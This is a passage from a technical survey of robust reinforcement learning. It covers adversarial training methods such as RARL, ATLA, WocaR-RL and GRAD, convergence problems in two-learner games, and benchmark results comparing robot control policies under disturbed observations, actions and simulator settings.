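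In the probabilistic version, an adversary takes over with a fixed probability q at each step and carries out the worst possible action. The agent maximises its expected return under this risk. For example, if a step along a canal road earns 10 when the robot steers and −100 when the adversary does, its expected return with q = 0.1 is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A step along an inland road earns 7 when the robot steers and 0 when the adversary does, so its expected return is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. The inland road is therefore the better choice, although the canal road would be better without the adversary.

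Tessler and colleagues prove that this is a robust Markov decision process with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set, and that the agent never needs to randomise. The agent's action and the adversary's contribute separately to the average, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its action from the adversary. In a small problem, a simple loop finds the solution. It first computes the agent's best response to the current adversary, which is an ordinary Markov decision process. It then switches the adversary, in each state, to the action with the lowest sum of reward and discounted future value. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ.

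In the noisy version, the action carried out is a weighted average of the agent's and the adversary's, which models a constant pull better than a sudden shove. The agent may need to randomise in this version. Suppose a robot must steer around a post, on either side. Steering is a number from −1 to 1, the agent's and adversary's commands count equally, and the reward is the square of their average. If the robot always steers one way, the adversary can steer the opposite way, sending the robot straight at the post for a reward of 0. If the robot instead chooses between −1 and 1 by flipping a fair coin, its average reward is at least ¼ whatever the adversary does. An actor that never randomises can't learn this policy.

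Both versions follow maximin, and both cover only disturbances that the robot's own motors could cause. Researchers still build on them; *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), for example, uses the probabilistic version. When Tessler and colleagues moved from small problems to neural networks, they replaced the exact adversary with a trained one, as in RARL.

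### Disturbed observations

A smudge on a robot's camera changes what the robot sees but not where it is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this case. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent some ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and s. Usually B(s) allows each number in the observation to be off by at most ε. The objective is to maximise the expected return against the worst choice of ŝ in every state.

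A policy that does this from every starting state may not exist. Suppose the adversary can swap the labels of two places, A and B, and the correct move is left in A and right in B. Then always going left is best for an agent that starts in A, and always going right is best for one that starts in B. The designer can still look for the policy with the best guarantee from a given starting state.

The 2020 work trains with a smoothness penalty. The program adds to the ordinary training loss a term that grows with

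max over ŝ in B(s) of the distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ)

so the policy learns to act alike on similar observations. The loss of return from a disturbance can't exceed a bound that depends on this distance, so shrinking it makes sense. But the penalty looks at one step at a time. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate what it misses with a valley that has a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. In fog an agent should take the wide bridge, and steering smoothly on the narrow one is no substitute.

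*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduces alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which accounts for an attack's effect on the agent's long-run reward. For a fixed agent, finding the worst observations is a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. ATLA alternates between training the attacker and training the agent, as RARL does. When the observations are camera images, the attacker has to choose changes to thousands of pixels. PA-ATLA (2022) splits this task in two. A learned component selects which action to mislead the agent towards, and a numerical calculation finds the change to the image that does it.

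Both methods approximate maximin with a learned attacker. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that these methods also need about twice as many simulator steps, because the attacker has to be trained too.

WocaR-RL, also from 2022, does without the attacker's practice. It trains a second critic on the worst case:

Q_worst(s, a) = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

where A(s′) contains the actions that some permitted observation could make the policy take in s′. The program works out A(s′) approximately from the network itself. The actor then trains on a mixture of the ordinary critic and this one. The rule is therefore a compromise like Hurwicz's, with the nominal return in place of the best one.

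More recent methods try to obtain the attacker with little extra computation. Nakanishi and colleagues show that, for a fixed agent, the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's, so the attacker doesn't need a separate one. Their method, VALT-SAC, computes the attack from the agent's critic and penalizes the attacker for departing from a chosen distribution of harmless errors. With relative entropy as the penalty, this would be Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule applied to the agent's observations. VALT-SAC can also learn from old episodes, whereas ATLA's attacker needs new ones from the current agent.

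Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, question whether the agent needs a different target. If no permitted disturbance changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is already robust, but networks learn it inaccurately. Li and colleagues therefore train the critic to reduce its largest error instead of its average one, and argue that the states where a disturbance does change the best action are negligibly few in complex tasks. An agent can still visit those few states often. A robot on a narrow bridge, for example, spends most of its time close to the line where the best steering switches from left to right.

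### When a penalty does the work of an adversary

For certain uncertainty sets, adding a simple penalty term to the ordinary return gives the worst-case return exactly, instead of only bounding the loss. The program can then train for the worst case without searching for the environment that produces it.

Consider the junction again, with street A worth 8 and street B worth 7. Nature may lower the reward for each street by an amount Δ, which can be negative, as long as exp(Δ_A) + exp(Δ_B) is at most 2. The worst-case reward of any policy π is then exactly

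Σ π(a) · r(a) + H(π) − log 2

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. Always taking street A guarantees 7.31. Taking it 73% of the time guarantees 7.62, which is the maximum, and nature's best reply makes the two streets equally good. The last term is a constant, so an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, as SAC does, also maximises the worst case over this set.

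Eysenbach and Levine proved a general version in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2022). Their result is exact for errors in the reward. For errors in the transition model, they proved only a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound requires a modified reward function and a set of models that depends on the policy. An entropy bonus therefore doesn't guarantee protection against whatever severity of ice a designer chooses.

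Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) obtained exact results for errors whose size is limited separately in each state. If the errors in a state's rewards form a vector of length at most ε, the worst case lowers the expected reward by ε times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which again favours randomising. If the errors in an action's transition probabilities have length at most ε, the worst case lowers the value of that action by γε times the length of V, the vector of all the state values, so the penalty changes with V. As Ho and colleagues pointed out, this second penalty is exact only if the errors may produce probabilities that are negative or don't sum to 1.

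In all these results, the weight on the penalty determines the size of the set. Many versions of SAC adjust the entropy weight automatically during training, so the designer doesn't know which set the agent has prepared for. Zouitine and colleagues use SAC inside IWOCS partly for its local robustness, but they still search for the worst models separately.

### Methods and rules

| Method | What is disturbed | Rule it approximates | What the approximation replaces |
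|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Simulator settings | Expected utility with a chosen prior | Nothing in the rule, but the prior is the designer's choice |
| RARL | Outside forces, at every step | Maximin | Inner minimum by a trained adversary; set of model errors by a few forces |
| RACER | Outside forces, at every step | A softened maximin | Inner minimum by an adversary that spares a falling robot |
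| M2TD3 | Simulator settings, fixed per episode | Maximin | Inner minimum by a few guesses and a critic; policies by ones that never randomise |
| IWOCS | Transition model, fixed per episode | Maximin | Set by a list of bad models |
| DR-SAC | Transition probabilities | Maximin, with a bonus for randomness | Inner minimum by a β-network; nominal model by a generator |
| Action-robust training | The agent's actions | Maximin | Inner minimum by a trained adversary; set by what the motors can do |
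| Smoothness penalty | Observations | A bound on the loss, one step at a time | Inner minimum by the largest change in the policy |
| ATLA, PA-ATLA | Observations | Maximin | Inner minimum by a trained attacker |
| WocaR-RL | Observations | A mixture of nominal and worst-case return | Inner minimum by a second critic |
| VALT-SAC | Observations | Worst case with a charge for departing from harmless errors | Inner minimum by an attack computed from the agent's critic |
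| Entropy bonus | Rewards | Maximin over a particular set | Nothing for rewards; a lower bound for transitions |

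## Does adversarial training reach the equilibrium?

RARL and several related methods replace an exact search for the worst case with a second learner, so the agent's guarantee depends on whether the two learners reach an equilibrium. If they do, the agent has a maximin policy, but otherwise its return during training is weak evidence of its return against a better opponent.

### Two learners and two coins

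Matching pennies is enough to show the difficulty. Let x stand for 2p − 1 and y for 2q − 1, where p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads. The first player's average payoff is then xy, the second's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.1, one simultaneous update is

x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so every update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 1.005. After 100 updates the distance has grown by a factor of 1.64. Garrido-Merchán describes the combined gradient as a pure rotation, which no step size can turn into movement toward the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, the players need 1,000 updates to circle the equilibrium as many times, and the distance still grows by 5%. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the players eventually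 circle near the edge of that range and keep passing through policies close to "always heads", whose exploitability is 1.

RARL trains its players in turns. If each player makes N updates per turn in this game, the pair moves round a fixed ellipse for any N below 20 and never gets closer to the centre. When N is above 20, the pair moves outwards again.

The extragradient method corrects the rotation with a small change to the update. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its starting point. Over 100 updates, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks to 0.61 times its initial value.

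Averaging is another remedy. Garrido-Merchán ran fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies, for 20,000 steps. The average frequency of heads was 0.5025 for both players, which is almost the equilibrium. But at every step the current policy was to show one side with certainty, which has an exploitability of 1, so an engineer who saved only the last policy would keep the most exploitable result of the run. With neural networks, keeping the average means storing all the past networks or training another one to imitate them.

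### Hills, valleys and missing equilibria

In matching pennies, each player's payoff is linear in its own probability of playing heads. A neural network's return varies irregularly with its weights, so the problem is neither concave in the agent's weights nor convex in the adversary's. Von Neumann's theorem therefore does not apply to the choice of weights, and it can matter who moves first.

In the example of the robot steering round a post, the adversary can hold the robot's reward to 0 if the robot must commit to one command first. If the adversary must commit first, the robot can always get at least ¼. Max-min is therefore 0 and min-max is ¼, so no pair of fixed commands is an equilibrium, and two networks that never randomise cannot reach one in this game.

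Learners can also settle at a point that isn't the equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which the agent picks θ and the adversary picks ω, both between −2 and 2, and the agent's payoff is θω − θ²ω². At the equilibrium, θ = ω = 0, the payoff is 0. But both gradients also vanish wherever θω = ½, and learners that take very small steps from a point with θω above ½ always end up on that curve. If θ and ω both start at about 0.79, they stop at θ = 0.5 and ω = 1.

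The payoff there is 0.25, the highest the agent could get, so the adversary has stopped at its least harmful setting. Switching to ω = −2 would lower the payoff to −2, the policy's worst case, but a training log would show 0.25. The extragradient method gets stuck on the same curve.

### Instability in a simple control problem

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of these complications and found that RARL can still fail. They used a linear-quadratic problem, in which the state changes linearly and the costs are squares. Their main example has a single number s as its state. The agent applies a control −K·s and the adversary a disturbance −L·s, which gives

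s′ = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) · s.

The system is stable if the bracket is between −1 and 1. At each step, the agent is penalized by the squares of the state and its control, and rewarded by 2.07 times the square of the disturbance, which is the adversary's penalty. Both learners have exact gradients. Under standard conditions, every point where both gradients are zero is an equilibrium, so the kind of trap just described can't occur. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

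Suppose the agent starts at K = −4.6. Without a disturbance the bracket is 0.63, and any deviation dies out. If K then stays fixed while the adversary improves, L rises steadily. At L = 2.47 the bracket reaches 1, and beyond that the state grows without limit. This K has no best adversary, because the adversary can make the agent's cost arbitrarily large.

A more cautious start, at K = −6.6, leads to a different failure. The adversary now converges to L = −2.56. With L then held fixed while the agent trains, the agent's cost per step is (K² − 12.6)s². This becomes negative once K rises above −3.55, because the agent then gains more from the adversary than it loses through the deviations. Weaker control keeps s large and sustains this gain, so the gradient teaches the agent to exploit this particular adversary by weakening the control until the system becomes unstable at K = −2.92.

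Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule works. The agent takes one small step, the adversary trains until it finds its best response, and then the agent steps again. The error bound is inversely proportional to the number of steps the agent takes.

This guarantee requires training to start from a safe K. K is safe if, when the system begins at rest, no disturbance adds more to the agent's loss than to the adversary's penalty. The largest possible ratio of loss to penalty is 1.76 at K = −4.6 and 0.91 at K = −6.6, so only the second is safe. Zhang, Hu and Başar also give a procedure that adjusts an unsafe K until this ratio falls below 1. In this example, even simple alternating updates converged after that adjustment.

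Pinto and colleagues, by contrast, reported that RARL made training more stable on simulated robots. The results may be compatible, since RARL caps the adversary's force, whereas the linear-quadratic game only penalizes the adversary for using more of it.

### Adversaries that are too weak or too strong

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "weak adversary dilemma". Zero-sum training doesn't guarantee that the attacker keeps improving, and once it stops, the agent overfits to the attacks it already knows. The agent's return rises, so this looks like success from its side.

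Their remedy makes the game no longer zero-sum. The attacker earns a reward for making the robot fall and receives a fixed penalty for each attack, which encourages it to attack when the robot is vulnerable. They argue that a robot under constant attack learns to move timidly instead of correcting its weaknesses. They report better walking on difficult ground and better tracking of fast whole-body movements on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. But the robot's equilibrium policy in this new game need not be a maximin policy, since the attacker's only goal is no longer to minimise the robot's return.

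The adversary can also have the advantage. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) points out that, when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller.

Wu and colleagues compared three adversaries on a simulated running task. RACER's adversary, which eases off when the robot is close to falling, led to higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored the danger. An adversary that pushed harder when the robot was close to falling severely destabilised training.

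### Noise, populations and anticipation

Kamalaruban and colleagues look for an equilibrium between two probability distributions over networks. The payoff, averaged over a random draw from each, is linear in either distribution, just as xy is linear in x and in y. The hills and valleys disappear, but each player now has infinitely many networks to mix. The method approximates the mixing with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

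θ ← θ + η · gradient + √(2η) · ε · ξ

where η is the step size, ξ is a standard normal random number and ε sets the strength of the noise. The weights keep wandering, and they spend more time where the payoff is high.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that noise moves the learners off the curve θω = ½ on average, but the guarantee covers only toy games. From θ = 0.5 and ω = 1, with a step size of 0.1, the expected value of θω falls from 0.5 to about 0.489 after two updates. This shows that the learners can leave the curve, but not that they reach the equilibrium. The calculation also assumes noise a hundred times as strong as in the test runs on these games.

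They also trained agents on eight MuJoCo tasks and then changed the robots' mass and friction. The noisy method performed better after these changes than ordinary and extragradient training, and it succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where earlier action-robust training had failed. However, it was tuned over 24 combinations of exploration settings per task, compared with 6 for the alternatives.

Two details make it doubtful that the gain comes from reaching a mixed equilibrium. Agents trained with the noise but without an adversary did about as well as ordinary adversarially trained agents, or better. The method also outputs a single network with averaged weights instead of a random mixture of networks. In the steering game, averaging a network that steers left with one that steers right could produce a network that drives into the post.

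Training against a *population of adversaries* is a more direct defence against overfitting. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training the agent against several adversaries and drawing one at random for each episode. But if every adversary is equally likely to be drawn, the agent maximises its average return against them, as with domain randomisation. To approach maximin, the program would have to draw the more damaging adversaries more often.

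In *leader-follower training*, the agent accounts for how the adversary will respond. In the coin game, the first player anticipates that y will become y − 0.1x, so it maximises x(y − 0.1x) instead of xy. This adds a pull towards the centre, and the distance from the equilibrium shrinks to about 0.605 of its starting value in 100 updates, almost the same as with extragradient. Garrido-Merchán notes that such anticipation has no general guarantee and can lead to a point that isn't an equilibrium. In 2022, Huang and colleagues built RRL-Stack, a leader-follower method for robust reinforcement learning in which the players' rewards need not sum to zero. The schedule that Zhang, Hu and Başar proved to converge also has a leader-follower structure, because the adversary responds fully before each of the agent's steps.

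*Bounded-rationality curricula* start with an adversary that acts quite randomly and reduce the randomness during training. An entropy bonus with weight τ produces this randomness. If both players in matching pennies receive the bonus, it adds a pull of roughly −τx on the first player and −τy on the second near the equilibrium. With τ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks as fast as with extragradient. At the same step size, the players spiral outwards again when τ is below 0.05, so the step size has to shrink along with the bonus. For a fixed τ, the players approach a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which both still make some random mistakes. This equilibrium approaches an ordinary one as τ goes to zero.

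### Adding one best response at a time

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, avoid the problem of two learners chasing each other. Each side keeps a list of finished policies and a probability for using each one. The program repeats four steps:

1. Train a new policy for each side against the other side's current mixture, which stays fixed during training.
2. Add the new policies to the lists.
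3. Run episodes between every pair of policies and record the average returns in a matrix.
4. Solve that small matrix game to get new mixtures.

In matching pennies, suppose both sides start with only "always heads". The second player's best response is "always tails", so it adds that policy to its list and plays it in the solution to the new matrix game. The first player responds by adding "always tails" as well. Both lists now contain heads and tails, the solution to the matrix game is for each side to play each policy half the time, and neither side can find a policy that does better.

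Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, prove that their version, GRAD, reaches an approximate equilibrium if the task has a finite horizon and a fixed number of discrete actions. It must get there eventually because each round before then adds a new deterministic policy to the lists, and only finitely many exist. The proof also assumes that each trained response comes within ε/4 of the best possible one, so if the two newest responses together gain less than ε/2, perfect responses would together gain less than ε.

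Both conditions are hard to meet with neural networks. In the worst case the program must add every deterministic policy, and even a small task can have a trillion of them. It is also hard to check that a trained attacker is close to the best one. If the attacker isn't, the program may stop early and report an equilibrium that a better attacker could still exploit.

Most of the other guarantees are also limited to tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions to list. Wu and colleagues state that an equilibrium exists in zero-sum Markov games with finite states and actions. The convergence proof for fictitious play covers finite matrix games, and the loop by Tessler and colleagues that shrinks its error by a factor of γ each round needs a table of values. The linear-quadratic guarantee covers continuous states, but only with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

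### Wind that can't reverse at once

Most adversaries in this field can push a robot hard to the left at one moment and hard to the right at the next. Liang and colleagues added a limit on such changes. If p_t is the disturbance at step t, the attacker must satisfy

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_t − p_{t+1}‖ ≤ ε̄

where ‖·‖ is the size of a disturbance. They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, and to ε/10 in some of the smaller tasks. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect and the usual attacker returns.

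They trained GRAD on five MuJoCo tasks, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, against attackers under both limits. For each method, they trained ten agents from different random seeds and reported the one with the median result under attack. They then trained attackers from scratch against each finished agent and averaged the returns over 100 episodes.

- When attackers disturbed the observations under both limits, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. The alternatives included WocaR and a version of PA-ATLA trained against the same kind of attacker.
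- When they disturbed the actions, GRAD's lead on the humanoid was 17% against the usual attackers and 40% against those under both limits.
- When they disturbed both observations and actions under both limits, the lead was at least 10% on every task and 30% on several.

GRAD also did better than the action-robust agents when random actions replaced up to 20% of its own, although it had not trained for this. Without any attack, its returns were comparable to those of the other agents.

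Some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier tasks and 20 million on the two harder ones, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 to 10 million. The experiment doesn't measure how close GRAD came to an equilibrium, since the proof does not cover continuous actions.

In a side experiment, WocaR's return was lowest with the limit ε̄ at about 0.02 and improved as Liang and colleagues relaxed it. But relaxing the limit can't improve the true worst case, because every attack allowed under a tight limit is also allowed under a loose one. The less restricted attackers must have missed attacks that the more restricted ones found. Liang and colleagues suggest that the tighter limit makes the search easier. WocaR's return against the usual attackers therefore overestimated its worst case, and the same error is possible for GRAD.

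### Robust policies with low returns

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ask why adversarial training lowers return so much in undisturbed conditions. Like Li, Zhang and colleagues, they assume that the permitted disturbances of the observations never change which action is best, so perfect training for either return or robustness would lead to the same policy.

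In practice, adversarial training doesn't reach the equilibrium. Li, Lv and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong smoothness assumptions, it approaches a stationary policy, meaning one where the gradient is zero. The remaining error depends on how well the adversary has trained. Standard training has a similar guarantee, but neither guarantee implies that the policy is the best one. Their comparison on four MuJoCo tasks shows how far apart the two kinds of training end up.

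| Task | Standard, no attack | Adversarial, no attack | Standard, worst of six attacks | Adversarial, worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training raised the worst measured return on every task and lowered the undisturbed return by 32% to 72%. On Hopper, one of the attacks increased the adversarially trained agent's average return from 2,101 to 3,156. Because the attack changed only what the agent saw, the robot must have been capable of better behaviour than training had found.

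Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the low returns to traps that the strongest adversary creates. A robot that stands still may earn a modest return whatever it sees. A steady walk would earn more, even under attack, but a robot that has only half learned to walk is easy to topple. Every small change towards walking therefore lowers the worst-case return, so the gradient leads back to standing still.

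Their method, BARPO, varies the adversary's strength during training to help the agent get past such stages, without changing the optimal policy it is meant to reach. They report higher returns than with plain adversarial training, with and without attacks. This suggests that robustness itself did not require all of the lost return.

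## How robust are the trained agents when tested hard?

Li, Lv and colleagues tested their adversarially trained agents with six attacks, but another attack might have lowered the returns further. Because a test can miss the worst conditions, the lowest return it finds is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. An engineer who wants to guarantee a minimum return needs to prove a lower bound.

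### Bounds from above and from below

When only a few simulator settings are uncertain, testers usually try a grid of values. Tanabe and colleagues tried ten values of each setting, which required 10, 100 or 1,000 simulators for one, two or three uncertain settings. With six uncertain settings, the same grid would need a million. A grid can also miss failures between its values. Ten evenly spaced values of friction between 0.1 and 3 are about 0.32 apart, so a robot that falls only in a narrow range between two of those values would pass the test.

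Chance, by contrast, can make the measured worst case too low. Tanabe and colleagues averaged 30 episodes in each simulator. Suppose a robot's expected return is 1,000 in each of 1,000 simulators, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 300. The averages then have a standard deviation of about 55, and the lowest is typically near 820. So a measured worst case is reliably an upper bound on the true one only if the tester runs enough episodes. Rerunning the worst simulator with fresh episodes removes most of this error.

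For disturbed observations, some methods prove part of a lower bound by computing limits that a network's output can't cross for any observation within ε of the true one. The simplest, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose a sensor reading x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, one unit computes 1 + x, another computes 1 − x, and the output is their sum. Each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the method certifies an output between 1.8 and 2.2, although the true output is always 2. The bound is loose because the method allows x to be high in one unit and low in the other, just as the rectangular set allowed the wind to blow against the robot in both directions. A tighter method called CROWN tracks how the units depend on the input and would find the exact answer here.

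Limits on the action must still be converted into a limit on the return, and this step can lose even more precision. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step with γ = 0.99, for a total of 100, and a certificate shows that no disturbance can change its action with a probability above 1% at any step. A proof that uses nothing else about the task has to assume that one changed action ends all further reward. The guaranteed return is then only about 50, or 16 if the limit is 5% instead of 1%. Such a guarantee may be about right for a robot on a cliff path, but it is far too low for a robot that can recover from a stumble.

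Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) compared the two kinds of bound in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. While training an agent with the smoothness penalty, they tracked how far a disturbance could move its policy, using certified limits for an upper bound and a ten-step search for a lower bound. The gap between the bounds was huge, and the true value could have been anywhere inside it. None of the robot experiments below includes a certified return, so all their worst cases are measured.

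### Domain randomisation against trained adversaries

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*) to give the field a common test. It has six MuJoCo tasks: a four-legged ant, a running half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that must stand up, and a pole balanced on a cart. Each task comes with ranges for up to three masses or friction coefficients, and with a separate set of outside forces modelled on RARL's.

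The comparison covers five methods on every task except the pole, with three uncertain settings per task. All five methods use TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and were trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the lowest return on the grid for each seed, averaged over the seeds.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
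| TD3, nominal model only | −124 | −546 | 69 | 64,577 | 114 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 64,887 | 1,318 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 67,822 | 360 |
| Noisy action-robust training | −745 | −819 | 6 | 48,318 | 16 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 2,032 | 274 | 71,901 | 2,214 |

Domain randomisation, which maximises the average return, has a higher worst case than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but a lower one on Ant and HumanoidStandup. (The paper's commentary swaps these two groups.) The HumanoidStandup results vary so much between seeds, with standard deviations from 11,000 to 30,000, that most of the ranking there is unreliable.

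Tanabe and colleagues had found a more lopsided result, with domain randomisation beating RARL on 18 of 19 tasks. The comparison was not quite fair, because their version of RARL used DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3. But their own method, when also run with DDPG, beat RARL on all 19 tasks, which suggests that the older algorithm does not fully explain RARL's poor results.

RARL may lose partly because it trains against disturbances that change at every step, while the settings in these tests stay fixed. Its adversary may also be weak. Against that adversary, RARL's agent earned 3,450 on Walker and 1,040 on Hopper, compared with 360 and 170 in the worst fixed simulator. In the suite, the adversary can change the simulator's parameters at each step. If it had the same ranges as the tests, it could have lowered the scores as far as the worst fixed simulator did by choosing those settings and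 keeping them.

The contrast is even greater for noisy action-robust training, whose agent earned 10,990 on HalfCheetah against its own adversary but −819 in the worst simulator. That adversary can only interfere with the agent's actions, so it gave the agent little practice with a heavier body or a slippery floor. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), by Gu, Shi and colleagues, tests for this kind of gap more broadly, with more than sixty tasks in which the tester can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. Every standard and robust algorithm they tried had significant weaknesses.

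M2TD3 has the best worst case on four of the five tasks in the table, and its average return over the grid was higher than plain TD3's on all five. However, Tanabe and colleagues also report six tasks on which domain randomisation had the higher worst case. On a version of HalfCheetah with a narrower range of settings, domain randomisation's worst case was 6,760 and M2TD3's was 5,270. A true maximin policy has the highest possible worst case, so unless the measurement is badly off, M2TD3 fell at least 1,490 short of that maximum. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising an average. An agent trained to maximise its average return can therefore have a better worst case than one trained, less successfully, to maximise the worst case itself.

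Scores for the same method can also differ a lot between papers. On Ant with three uncertain settings, M2TD3's worst-case score was 100 in its original paper and 2,323 in the suite. On Hopper, the scores were close, at 284 and 274. The suite used the original M2TD3 code and based its uncertainty sets on the original ones, but small differences in the ranges could matter a great deal because a robot with almost no mass or friction behaves chaotically.

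### How far is the best known policy from the optimum?

Nobody knows the true maximin value of these tasks, but any policy with a higher measured worst case shows that earlier policies had room to improve. Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with Tanabe and colleagues' published scores on eleven tasks. The improvement was large on Hopper with uncertain friction and mass, where the worst-case score was 468 for domain randomisation, 533 for M2TD3 and about 3,270 for IWOCS.

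M2TD3 had therefore reached at most about a sixth of what was possible on that grid. Agreement between methods is weak evidence that either is near the optimum, because they may share a weakness. Before IWOCS, the small gap between 533 and 468 could have suggested that M2TD3 and domain randomisation were both close to the task's limit. Both methods used TD3, while IWOCS trains its agents with SAC, so some of the improvement may come from the algorithm rather than the search for worst cases.

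On Ant with two uncertain settings, however, the IWOCS agent had a lower worst-case score than plain TD3, even though IWOCS prepares for the worst case and TD3 trains only on the nominal model. Zouitine and colleagues use a scale on which TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, and IWOCS scored −0.27. They suspect that the extreme settings gave IWOCS misleading training data.

On the same scale, IWOCS averages 1.88 over the eleven tasks, but much of its apparent lead over M2TD3 comes from the two Hopper tasks, where it scores 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its average is 1.08, and it beats M2TD3 on four of the remaining nine tasks.

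IWOCS doesn't always find the best policy it can, either. In ten runs on HumanoidStandup, its final worst case ranged from 56,700 to 74,600, and four of the runs stopped at the lowest figure after a single round. An upper limit on the maximin value would help. In principle, the best return achievable in any single model in the set provides one, because no policy's worst case can exceed it. Computing that return would require a perfect agent for the model, though, and a trained neural network's score is only a lower bound on it.

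### 2,328 attackers for each agent

A grid tests robustness to disturbed observations poorly, because an attacker can choose a different disturbance in every state. Testers instead train an attacker against the finished agent. The attacker's strength depends on training settings such as the learning rate, so a badly tuned attacker makes any agent look robust.

Andam and colleagues therefore trained 2,328 attackers for each agent, compared with the 30 to 200 they describe as typical of earlier work. The attackers were of three types:

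- 432 used Robust SARSA, which trains a critic for the finished agent and looks for observations that lead it to actions with low estimated value.
- 600 used SA-RL, the type of attacker in ATLA.
- 1,296 used PA-AD, the type in PA-ATLA.

They trained agents with six methods on three MuJoCo tasks. One method, Radial, trains on a bound for how much a disturbance could worsen the ordinary training loss. Another, Advis, is their own. It reweights each episode from ordinary training by how likely its actions would have been if a disturbance had made good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as possible. The weighted average estimates the return under attack without needing an attacker.

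Each agent trained for 2 million steps, and each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. Evaluating the six methods took about 8,292 CPU-hours per task. In the table, the first number is the undisturbed return and the second is the lowest return any attacker achieved.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
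| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

WocaR-RL has the highest undisturbed return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but the lowest return under attack on all three tasks. Advis has the highest return under attack on all three, but its undisturbed return on Hopper is about 950 lower than the smoothness penalty's. Surprisingly, the penalty performs better under attack on HalfCheetah and Hopper than the three older methods that account for an attack's long-run effects, even though it considers only one step at a time.

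The strongest attacker settings hardly transferred from one defence to another. For each defence, Andam and colleagues picked out the most damaging 5% of the 432 combinations of settings for PA-AD, or about 22 combinations. They measured the overlap between defences with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of combinations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 22 share four combinations, the similarity is 4/40, or 0.1. The similarity was low across the six defences, so an attacker tuned against one agent gives little information about another.

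Testing an agent against many attackers can still overstate its robustness if they are all of one type. On Walker2d, the best of the 600 SA-RL attackers reduced the PA-ATLA agent's score to 4,701, while the best Robust SARSA attacker reduced it to 1,624. Against the Advis agent, however, SA-RL was the strongest of the three attacker types.

The number of attack settings tested also matters. A tester who tries 30 random settings has a 74% chance of trying none of the most damaging 1%. Andam and colleagues ran random searches of up to 56 settings for the Robust SARSA attack against PA-ATLA. None found a stronger attack than the full grid search did, although the larger searches came close.

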